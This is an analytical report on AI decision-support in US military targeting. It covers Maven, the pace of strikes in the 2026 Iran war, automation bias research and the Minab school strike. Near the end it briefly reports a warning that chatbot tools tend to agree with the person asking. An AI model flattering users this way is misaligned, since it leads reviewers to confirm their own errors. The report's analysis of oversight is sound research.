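A command could also automate part of the review. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a June 2025 demonstration of a Palantir tool that scans reports and other unstructured data for signs of civilians at risk. Staff would have struggled to search that material by hand in the time available.

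### Several reviews on one screen

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a March 2026 talk quoted by CSIS that before Maven, people moved detections between several systems. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes the platform that replaced those systems as a "single pane of glass."

A single targeting recommendation can combine several judgements (what the object is, where it is, who is nearby and which weapon suits it), and one click accepts them all. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that operators verify less when a system merges several analytical steps into one recommendation, particularly when events move fast. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson describes an artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept",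 with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. This account covers one soldier and doesn't show how many of the targets were wrong.

The chance to question a target moved from the people at each transfer to the operator at the screen and the officer who approves the request. Using one platform doesn't make this change necessary. Probasco explains that Maven can change what users see according to their role and sends requests up the chain of command. One platform could therefore require an analyst to approve the identification and a lawyer to approve the legal basis, each on a separate page. An auditor needs the log to see who approved which part, and can't tell from the number of programs.

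### Choices made before the target appears

An analyst can decide whether a four-year-old image is recent enough for a particular building. If the software accepts images up to five years old by default, that decision has already been made for every building, and the analyst may not know that the setting exists.

Blanchard and Bruun observe that both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems can require people to make targeting decisions as early as design and development. These include the score a detection needs before it appears, the data sources the software searches and what it does when a field is empty. Developers, contractors and the officers who approve the configuration now make these choices, which the analyst used to make on the day. A setting can even determine whether a human makes a decision at all. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which an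 operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself.

Early choices can also help. A default setting that requires a recent image protects every site, including those a tired analyst would have approved without a careful check, and developers can correct a bad setting for everyone at once.

The system's settings may change often. The 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven in 90-day cycles of building, testing and feedback, according to Probasco. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it. This is a good way to build software, but it means that two strikes a few months apart may have relied on different settings.

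### Where the pace figures come from

The most repeated comparison is that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which units fire at practice targets. CSIS links it to the 2023 and 2024 exercises, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date it to 2022. Probasco leaves out operational details because the system is in use, so readers can't tell how the corps measured the match. The count of 20 also excludes staff at the 21 or more companies that supplied and adjusted the software, some of whom made the early choices just described.

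Army leaders hoped to have firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour. These include decisions to dismiss a target, so not every decision would lead to a strike. That rate is one decision every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people split the decisions evenly and worked separately, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

According to GZERO Media, Manson said that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. In her book, an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credits language models with a fivefold gain in speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Both claims give a factor of five, but they reached the public through the same journalist, so they don't confirm each other. "Process" is also undefined, and could mean anything from placing a dot on a map to completing a target folder.

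Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026), citing military fact sheets and statements, reported strikes on more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first day. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* found that the pace later settled at 300 to 500 a day.

The first day's targets came from a long-standing CENTCOM list, so the total can't simply be credited to software. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the campaign followed "months and in some cases years" of planning against those targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. Once a list is finished, the number of strikes in a day depends heavily on aircraft, crews and munitions. CSIS attributes the slower pace afterwards to maintenance, rest and the cost of long-range missiles. It adds that the list was probably running out and that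 new targets take time to develop.

CSIS also calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), however, notes that the 1991 Gulf War began with strikes on 150 targets, which would make the increase about sevenfold. The US military described the firepower as roughly double that of the first day in Iraq in 2003, although firepower and the number of targets are different measures.

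Maven probably helped, particularly once staff had to find new targets. But Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance in the war, and according to Lawfare, the programme has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years.

### Processed, approved and struck

A person may reject a target that software has processed, and a commander may approve one that units never attack. The public figures above cover processing and striking but not approval, so nobody outside the military can use them to calculate how often people rejected targets.

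Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM Reports Strikes on Over 5,000 Iranian Targets in First Ten Days* gives a ten-day total about equal to what Maven would process in one day at Manson's higher rate of 5,000. If Maven kept up that rate for all ten days, US forces struck only about one in ten of what it processed. The gap could reflect careful review, a shortage of aircraft or the same objects reappearing each day.

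The next table uses the first-day figure and the count from Kurdistan24, and a four-day count from Airwars. The later totals come from CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026), and from a White House count in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Most are rounded minimums, so the daily averages are rough.

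| End of day | Targets struck by US forces so far | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | More than 2,000 | 333 |
| 10 | More than 5,000 | 500 |
| 13 | About 6,000 | 333 |
| 29 | More than 11,000 | 313 |
| 38 | More than 13,000 | 222 |

These are counts of targets. Airwars warns that militaries also publish counts of strikes and of munitions, and that the three have no fixed ratio. One target may be hit by several strikes, and one strike may use several bombs. Some totals for this war also add Israel's targets to the American ones.

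### How long a final review could last

If one team worked without a pause and made 1,000 decisions in a day, it would have about 86 seconds for each. Ten teams sharing those decisions would have about 14 minutes for each. The last column instead starts from the assumption that a proper check takes 30 minutes.

| Targets a day | One team | Ten teams | Teams needed at all times for 30-minute checks |
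|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4 min 48 s | 48 min | 7 |
| 500 | 2 min 53 s | 29 min | 11 |
| 1,000 | 86 s | 14 min | 21 |
| 5,000 | 17 s | 2 min 53 s | 105 |

The formula for the last column is:

teams on duty = targets per day × minutes per check ÷ 1,440

With eight-hour shifts, the command needs three times as many teams to cover a full day. The figure of ten teams is invented, but a legislator could ask a command for the real number and put it into the formula. At 5,000 a day, a single team would have about 17 seconds for each, slightly less than the 20 seconds one Israeli officer said he spent on each name from Lavender.

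For Iran, the calculation applies only to the checks that staff made on the day of the attack. Analysts may have spent weeks on a target folder in 2024, and lawyers may have reviewed it long before the war. But nobody could check in advance how people would be using the site that morning. Ten teams making that last check on 1,000 targets would have had an average of at most 14 minutes per target.

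An average time per target can also hide a sensible division of effort. Ten teams have a total of 14,400 minutes a day. If 800 targets are isolated radars and launchers that take 5 minutes each, the teams have 52 minutes for each of the other 200. This works if staff can tell which targets are difficult, but a wrong record that looks ordinary would get only 5 minutes.

Lack of time is a weak defence when the attacker chose the schedule. Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that deliberately compressing the time for verification can't excuse a failure to take precautions. A crew facing a launcher that is about to fire has a real emergency, but a command that opens a campaign with 1,000 planned strikes could usually have planned 500 or found more reviewers.

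### Who decides when a person approves

Stating the official position in March 2026, CENTCOM commander Admiral Brad Cooper said that AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, but that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Democracy Now! broadcast a clip of his remarks.

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the assumption that these systems are harmless because a person makes the final decision. Their case study is the reported Israeli use of AI after 7 October 2023. They argue that decision support has become part of identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Speed, system errors and cognitive bias can then distort any remaining oversight.

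Suppose software evaluates 40 ways to act against a target, including waiting until evening, and shows an officer the three fastest. The officer compares them carefully and picks the one with the lowest expected harm. Waiting might have harmed nobody, but the officer never saw that option. The law requires feasible precautions, and the software had already removed one that the officer was required to consider.

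Commanders have never seen every option, because human staff also leave things out of briefings. This is a good reason not to treat the manual process as the ideal, but it doesn't fully answer Dorsey and Bo. A single ranking rule can leave out the same kind of option across thousands of targets, while different staff officers leave out different things and a commander can ask them what they left out.

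The argument supports "constrain" better than "exclude". The Israeli military disputes the accounts of its tools, and the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear, according to RUSI. A command could gather useful evidence by recording how often officers ask for an option the software hadn't shown.

### The case for bounded use

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco begin with failures of the existing process. Large staffs and rigorous procedures did not prevent NATO from mistakenly bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or a US aircraft from striking a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

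One paper recommends decision support for repeated tasks in which staff have to interpret large amounts of mixed data, with people still making the judgements. It also recommends that commands have support teams for data and evaluation, and notes that the tools will bring new risks as well as remove old ones. Its two case studies are the supply of ammunition to artillery units and the joint air tasking cycle, which plans each day's flights and needs 72 hours of lead time.

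The tools they propose for these tasks don't exist yet, so the gains in speed and staffing are forecasts. They see data as the main obstacle, since much of it sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. Until a tool can read those files, it may recommend an aircraft that is under repair.

Shortening the air tasking cycle from 72 hours to 24 could protect civilians because plans would rely on fresher intelligence, but this depends on which steps the command shortens. Suppose staff spend 60 of the 72 hours collecting data and coordinating units, and 12 checking targets. Software that cuts the 60 hours to 12 would produce a 24-hour cycle without reducing the time for checks. The command could also reach 24 hours by cutting collection and coordination to 22 hours and checks to 2. A reviewer can distinguish these two cycles only with a record of the time staff spent on each step.

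## Whether human reviewers catch a model's errors

A reviewer who has time to check a target may still miss what is wrong with it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement, even when there is evidence that the machine does better.

### How the two tendencies arise

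Automation bias often develops when a machine works well. An analyst who has checked 200 detections and found no mistakes will probably look less carefully at the next one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

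A better model can therefore let more errors through. Suppose a model gets 10 of every 100 proposals wrong and an alert reviewer catches 8, so 2 get past. The developers cut the errors to 4 in 100, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 1, so now 3 get past. (The numbers are invented, and a big enough improvement in the model would outweigh the reviewer's inattention.)

Psychologists separate errors of commission, in which someone acts on a machine's wrong output, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. A reviewer who approves a school as a target because the software labelled it a barracks makes an error of commission, while one who overlooks a family car because the detector didn't mark it makes an error of omission.

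Algorithm aversion often follows a visible failure, which can make people distrust a normally reliable system. People also rely on the machine more when they doubt their own ability, and may dismiss its good advice when they are very sure of themselves.

Trusting machines too much and trusting them too little have both contributed to deaths. In 2003 the automated tracking and identification functions of the US Patriot air defence system failed in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that crews routinely defaulted to the automated settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the plane correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Telling crews to be more sceptical of machines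 might have helped in 2003, but it would have been the wrong advice for the crew of the Vincennes.

Reviewers can also be right to ignore a model. When Maven's first algorithms reached Somalia, the software assessed each video frame separately, so its marks flickered on and off, and it marked far too much. The analysts soon stopped using it, Katrina Manson explains in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. They returned to it with help from a specialist who worked alongside them, and sceptics began to change their minds when an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom nobody had seen. A single success like that is memorable but weak evidence of reliability.

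### The cadet experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested both tendencies on cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become army officers. In May 2025 the director of a compulsory course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey in return for a little course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

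Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile, using a guide to wing and tail shapes. After five practice rounds, they completed ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and the pictures hid some of the features. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing, and was right or wrong at random. In a control condition, participants received no recommendation and their first answer stood.

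This table's figures on following and rejecting advice cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice themselves.

| Measure | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all AI rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
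| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, share of all AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to make a mistake by following the AI. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes towards AI. The cadets made only 20 such mistakes, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their adjusted rate runs from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

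The 8.3 per cent understates the share of AI errors that got past the cadets, because it leaves out those who had already chosen the wrong answer when they saw the AI agree. A rough estimate from the practice scores is that, in 100 rounds with wrong advice, cadets would have started with the wrong answer in about 23 and switched to it in another 8, so they would have caught about 69 of the errors. The same calculation gives about 34 for the public. The true numbers caught could well be lower, because the practice rounds had no time limit and no hidden features.

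The figures for aversion are probably much too high. About half of the cadets' 516 AI rounds, or 258, should have had correct advice, and the study counts 229 of those (89 per cent) as rejections. But most cadets would have had the right answer already, so they had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer. The study is much better evidence about automation bias than about aversion.

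It isn't clear what protected the cadets from automation bias. They may have learned to handle advice from machines, or they may have been better at recognising the aircraft. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. Both groups also changed their answers almost as often for a human analyst as for an AI, so part of the effect may be a general readiness to take advice.

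Several features of the experiment make it easier than reviewing real targets. The AI was wrong about half the time, which should keep people alert, whereas a good detector is rarely wrong. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, but an operator looking at an already marked map hasn't done that. They also had the evidence in front of them, and none of the pictures were years out of date, as information about a real target can be. The experiment also couldn't test errors of omission.

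Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and recommend repeating the work with sergeants and with mid-career and senior officers. They also cite two studies by Paul Lushenko, one of them with Robert Sparrow, in which US military respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how it should be used. Those studies measured attitudes, and an officer who is cautious about AI can still miss a wrong label at the end of a shift.

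### The earlier survey of nine countries

The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's survey of 9,000 adults. They theorized that a little knowledge of AI is riskier than none. They expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, beginners to be overconfident, and people who know a lot to judge it about right.

As predicted, the estimated chance that someone would change an answer after AI advice was highest, at 25 per cent, for people with a moderate AI background. It was 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. This could mean that a short introductory course makes reviewers too trusting, but the survey compared different people and didn't follow anyone through a course.

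However, the survey measured switching, and half of all switches might have been improvements because the advice was right or wrong at random. A person who switched 25 per cent of the time may have ended up more accurate than one who switched 16 per cent. The top of the curve also rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly. In the later cadet study, AI background didn't significantly predict who followed wrong advice. This counts somewhat against the theory, although the analysis tested for a straight-line relationship and the theory predicts a curve.

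### The targeter who clicked "accept"

Manson described an artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" while using the real software as part of his job, a situation the experiments can't reproduce. The account is third-hand, since GZERO Media summarized what she said about an unnamed man.

The account is good evidence that the interface lets a user accept proposals in quick succession without knowing the reason for each. It also suggests that a sceptic can become a heavy user, as the research on reliable automation would predict. A legislator could reasonably cite it as a reason to ask for data.

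One soldier's experience can't show how common the habit is. The targeter was accepting "potential targets", so later checks may have caught any mistakes. He may have been right to accept them all, if the detections were good and another person checked them afterwards. GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI war machine* goes further, saying that operators are "increasingly clicking" accept. Manson may have other interviews that support this, but the one published example doesn't show an increase.

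In the interview with Hendrix, Manson draws on her reporting from 2023 and 2024. She says the people building the Maven Smart System counted six points in their decision loop where a human took part. Computers were replacing people at three of these, and at a fourth the human was becoming a supervisor. She says the military would have to disclose more before outsiders could judge the result, including how many separate sources staff use to check each target. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she also asks whether operators first doubt the machine or themselves, which an experiment could answer.

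### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Showing sources and their dates.** A reviewer who sees the label "barracks, from an image of March 2016" knows what to check. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that found the most effective designs get people to question an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A link to the original image is therefore probably more useful than a paragraph on how the model reached its answer. But a list of sources may reassure a reviewer who never opens them, so the log should record whether anyone did.

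In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) imagine software that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human reviewer looks at the footage, sees no weapon and corrects the mistake. This requires access to the footage but no understanding of the model.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The rates for comparable members of the public were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. (The study's summary tables give higher overall rates of switching, but the cadets switch less than the public in both sets of figures.) Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign that their trust was well calibrated to the system's reliability. But the advice was equally likely to be right under both descriptions,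 so the cadets' response, though sensible given what they had been told, did not help them spot the wrong answers.

A confidence score is useful only if someone has tested it. About 90 in 100 of the detections that a model scores at 90 per cent should be correct. Even then, the score applies only to the label the model assigns, not to how people are using a building.

Reviewers could judge a detection before seeing the machine's answer. The software would show the marked object but hide its label until the reviewer had entered one. Any disagreement would then be visible, and the reviewer would have to deal with it. In both aircraft experiments, every participant judged first. Without a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, the experiments can't show how much this method helps.

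The method takes time and doesn't suit every task. A detector, for example, is useful largely because it finds things people haven't noticed. A reviewer using a chatbot should also avoid telling it their own first answer. Manson told the radio programme Fresh Air (2026) that a former adviser to US Central Command had warned her that these tools tend to agree with the person asking. Officials say the software runs hidden checks for this and other faults before it replies, but she hasn't seen them work.

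A command can test reviewers by mixing proposals it knows are wrong into the normal queue and counting how many they reject. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), an experiment on displays, used a similar design. Of the simulated AI's eight suggestions, five were the best available, two were second-rate and one was the worst. Participants didn't learn after each choice whether it was right, so they couldn't work out the pattern.

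In a real headquarters, the test needs a reliable way to stop planted targets from reaching a unit. The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as a closed base with an old but detailed record, because an obvious error like a hospital labelled as a tank would test very little. If the command plants many more errors than the model normally makes, reviewers may become more alert and the test will overstate how well they usually catch errors, though the extra alertness is itself useful.

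Planted errors also let the command tell reviewers quickly how they did. After a real strike, that feedback may take months, and several models may have contributed to one recommendation. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies how people misplace blame in these conditions, using a game in which one AI advises on attack, another advises on defence, and players have 30 seconds for each decision.

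**Limiting the number of cases per hour.** The case for a limit is strong in principle because the final check on each target may get little time. Horowitz and Kahn treat the effect of time pressure on automation bias as well established by earlier research. Their own survey adds little evidence for it. People switched answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time pressure can't be isolated. Wood and Rebera argue that judgement is a finite resource, which would support a limit, but their argument is philosophical and they give no number. A command could set its own limit by planting errors at 10, 20 and 40 cases an hour and seeing at what rate reviewers start to miss more of them.

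### What an approval rate can't show

A 95 per cent approval rate for a model's proposals could mean that the model works or that the reviewers are rubber-stamping them. The table shows three invented commands, each with 1,000 proposals and the same approval rate.

| | Command A | Command B | Command C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals from the model | 50 | 200 | 10 |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 40 | 40 | 0 |
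| Correct proposals rejected | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Approved | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Wrong proposals approved | 10 | 160 | 10 |
| Reviewer's catch rate | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Command A has a fairly good model and a careful reviewer. Command B has a poor model and a reviewer who misses most of its mistakes. Command C has an excellent model and a reviewer who catches none of its mistakes. Command C approves as few wrong targets as Command A, but nobody will notice if its model deteriorates.

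An auditor who read only the rejected proposals would conclude that commands A and B were equally careful, because reviewers in each rejected 50 proposals and were right about 40 of them. The two commands differ only in the proposals their reviewers approved.

The catch rate tells the reviewers apart:

catch rate = wrong proposals rejected ÷ all wrong proposals reviewed

It needs a second figure beside it, the share of correct proposals that the reviewer rejects, because someone who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100 per cent. If q is the share of proposals that are wrong, c the catch rate and r the share of correct proposals rejected, then:

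approval rate = (1 − q)(1 − r) + q(1 − c)

One approval rate can't determine three unknowns. A questionnaire about trust in the system can't supply the missing information either, because it measures people's attitudes rather than how much they rely on the system in practice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) discusses how to measure trust and reliance.

A command can measure the catch rate by planting errors, or by having a separate team use newer evidence to re-examine a random sample of all proposals, both approved and rejected. The random sample contains real mistakes, but it may contain very few. If 5 per cent of proposals are wrong, a sample of 200 will include about 10 errors. A reviewer who caught 9 of those 10 could have a true catch rate from about 60 to 98 per cent. With 50 planted errors and 45 caught, the range narrows to about 79 to 96 per cent. Unlike planted errors,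 the random sample also gives an estimate of how often the model is wrong.

The command should report separate catch rates for errors that the reviewer could find in the folder, such as a label that contradicts the attached image, and for errors that only outside evidence would reveal. For example, a folder may consistently describe a barracks because every source in it predates the school now on the site. If reviewers catch 95 per cent of the first kind and almost none of the second, telling them to pay closer attention won't help much. They need access to newer evidence and time to look for it.

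## The Minab school strike, step by step

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and the US target record apparently still described the building as military. Newer evidence didn't reach the people who developed the target.

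The public evidence about the site and the weapon is strong. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next to the school, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. But almost everything known about decisions inside the US military comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry.

### A base that became a school

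Satellite images show that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to The New York Times. The nearby watchtowers were removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field was marked on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. A base might fence off a store, so the fence alone proves little, but public entrances beside a sports field are much harder to explain as military. Analysts could also have found the school in open sources. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, as Albergotti (2026) notes in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

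Routine upkeep of the targeting database should have caught the change. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency data sent to CENTCOM still labelled the building a military target, and that officers there used this outdated data to create the strike coordinates. The agency had given Iran's navy less attention than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea. When the war began, the navy became a leading target, so CENTCOM depended on records that had been a low priority for years.

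CENTCOM was then responsible for verifying the data that other agencies had sent it. Intelligence officers are expected to compare old entries with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In March, investigators didn't yet know why nobody had checked the data, or whether the Defense Intelligence Agency had newer information that it hadn't passed on. The New York Times compares the case with the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, when military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

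### The analyst's note

An analyst had identified the building as a school as early as about 2019, a US official anonymously told the Associated Press (AP), according to its reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. The official said that the discovery had not spread far enough among the intelligence and military staffs, and that target developers didn't know the building was a school. Investigators found two central failures, which involved the analyst's remark and the lack of a link between computer systems, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays the Los Angeles Times. The remark was in a system that didn't feed the targeting database.

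So the right and wrong descriptions coexisted for about seven years. A formal request to correct the database entry could have ended this, but whether the analyst made one isn't public. If the analyst did, someone failed to act on it. If the analyst only entered a remark, the main fault was a system that allowed a remark about a school to stay where no target developer would see it.

Vetting could also have exposed the conflict, because it involves asking the imagery agency for its view. But vetting is optional, and it isn't known whether CENTCOM requested it for this site. Even then, an analyst could have found the conflict only by searching the system that held the remark or by looking at the imagery again.

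The seven years also make it hard to blame the mistake mainly on the rush before the war. CENTCOM had built up its list of Iranian targets over a long period. If comparing old and new images took half an hour per target, 13 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week. At three hours per target, 25 analysts could finish in three weeks. These times are invented, but a command that had planned for months could probably have found the staff.

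### The no-strike list and the missing civilian-harm review

A working school belongs on the no-strike list. It is unconfirmed whether this one was missing from it, but military experts told Albergotti that staff would have removed the site from the target list if anyone had identified it as a school.

Wes Bryant, one of the few people to speak about the case under his own name, told the AP that the no-strike list was well known to be out of date. From 2024 he worked at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office that Congress had ordered the Pentagon to set up. He said Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the office stopped its work updating the list.

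The cuts also affected the teams that advise on civilian harm before strikes. These teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess whether noncombatants are present and suggest ways to attack with less risk to them. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The article relays a September Bloomberg report citing unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

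An unnamed former Pentagon official told the AP that the bombing was a natural result of the staff cuts and Hegseth's emphasis on lethality, but this overstates their role in the original error. Hegseth took office in 2025, about a decade after the building was separated from the base and about six years after the analyst's remark. The civilian-protection office also hadn't corrected the record before the cuts.

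The cuts better explain why nobody caught the error in the last weeks. Review by a civilian-harm adviser was one of the few checks that didn't have to begin with the target record. An adviser would have started by asking who used the buildings in the area, while other staff were asking whether a listed target still served the campaign. An adviser might still have missed the school, particularly with more than 1,000 targets to cover.

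The standard estimate of civilian harm was much less likely to help, because it relies on the record's description of the target. CENTCOM has not publicly disclosed what estimate it made, or whether it made a separate one for this building.

### The compressed review

Former military leaders told Albergotti that the base was probably a deliberate target. Reviewers would normally recheck such a target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike to confirm that it was legitimate. If they saw anything odd, they would request a computer comparison of satellite images from different dates. The experts didn't know whether anyone had requested one for Minab.

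Staff had less time than usual to review and finalise targets because the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming assault at the start of the war, according to officials cited by Bloomberg, as relayed by Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing proposed target lists. With the Maven Smart System, they did much of this work in minutes, people familiar with the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg.

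That figure covers tasks such as checking whether each target fits the operation's objectives, so it doesn't show that staff verified each building in minutes. A Guard naval base fits a campaign against Iran's navy whether or not one of its former buildings is now a school, so checking that fit faster wouldn't by itself make the mistake more likely. Faster checks could even have helped prevent it if staff had used the time saved to compare images. The officials' account suggests that the time went toward meeting the schedule instead.

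### The morning of the strike

28 February was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Teachers heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at around 9:40 a.m. and started phoning parents to collect their children, two people told the AP. State media announced at 10:15 that schools across the country were closing. One father took his 10-year-old son away, drove to a supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later. Two young relatives had turned down a lift because their own father was on his way.

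The munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound, according to the AP's analysis of satellite images. Officials cited by Bloomberg said two Tomahawks hit the school, but Iranian accounts report at least three missiles.

The last chance to prevent the deaths was to call off the attack. Children in the yard and parents at the gates would have been strong evidence of a school, but nothing public shows that US forces had a sensor on the school or that anyone looked at it that morning. A cruise missile has no crew who could see a playground and turn back. Without live surveillance, the force would have depended entirely on having identified the building correctly beforehand.

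### How many people died

Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet on the first day of the war, so outsiders have had to investigate the strike from a distance. According to a Minab resident who spoke to the AP, doctors at the local hospital estimated that evening that they had at least 108 bodies and warned that this was probably too low.

Later figures come from Iranian officials, Iranian media and the monitoring group Airwars. Some were published in English by outlets with a stake in the story. *Do not forget Minab* appeared in the Tehran Times, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state. *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, summarizes a report by Iran's Press TV.

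| Deaths | Who states the figure | Details given |
|---|---|---|
| At least 175 | Iranian officials, in The New York Times in March | Mostly children |
| 168 | Iranian state media, including Press TV as relayed by Sputnik | 123 children aged 7 to 12 |
| 157 to 168 | Airwars, as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer | 157 people identified: 123 children aged 13 or younger and 34 adults |
| 156 | The Minab prosecutor, in Tehran Times | 120 students, 26 teachers, 7 parents and others |

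Airwars' range is the safest to use because the group spent months identifying individual victims. The 34 adults it counts include 26 school staff and five parents who each lost at least one child. It also estimates that 95 to 111 people were injured. The figure of 175 is the earliest in the table, and Iran's own later totals are lower.

### Human error, or too much reliance on Maven?

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people and the database for the strike. The sources were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, most of them unnamed. They said analysts missed changes in the satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the targeting data. The officials who spoke to The New York Times a week earlier also thought new technology was an unlikely cause, although investigators had examined whether AI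 models played a part. The Belgrade case somewhat supports these accounts, since it shows a military can make this kind of mistake without AI.

In September, officials cited by Bloomberg instead emphasized a series of preventable lapses. One was that some CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, and expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. In research on automation bias, this would be an error of omission.

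The failures of analysts and databases explain how the school came to be labeled as military, while over-reliance on Maven could explain why CENTCOM staff didn't question that label. Nothing public shows that a model proposed the school as a target, and the base was probably already on CENTCOM's list.

Albergotti's experts said that reviewers would ask for a computer comparison of images after noticing something odd. Bloomberg's officials said that staff expected the software to flag problems. If both accounts are right, a target could pass review without any image comparison, because the staff were waiting for a warning and the software would compare images only if someone asked. This is an inference from two sets of unnamed sources, and no official has confirmed it publicly.

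Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on why the review failed, because its sources took part in the inquiry and spoke after investigators had done most of their work. It still has serious gaps. It refers to "some" staff without giving a number, and it isn't public whether any of them handled the Minab record. The officials could also be sharing only the findings that suit them, and outsiders can't check their account against the report.

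Albergotti goes further than his sources and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have prevented it. A program that searched the web for every target might well have found the school. But CENTCOM already had advanced software, and it didn't prevent the strike. The software's ability to catch the error depended on whether anyone had set it to run that search, and on which targets.

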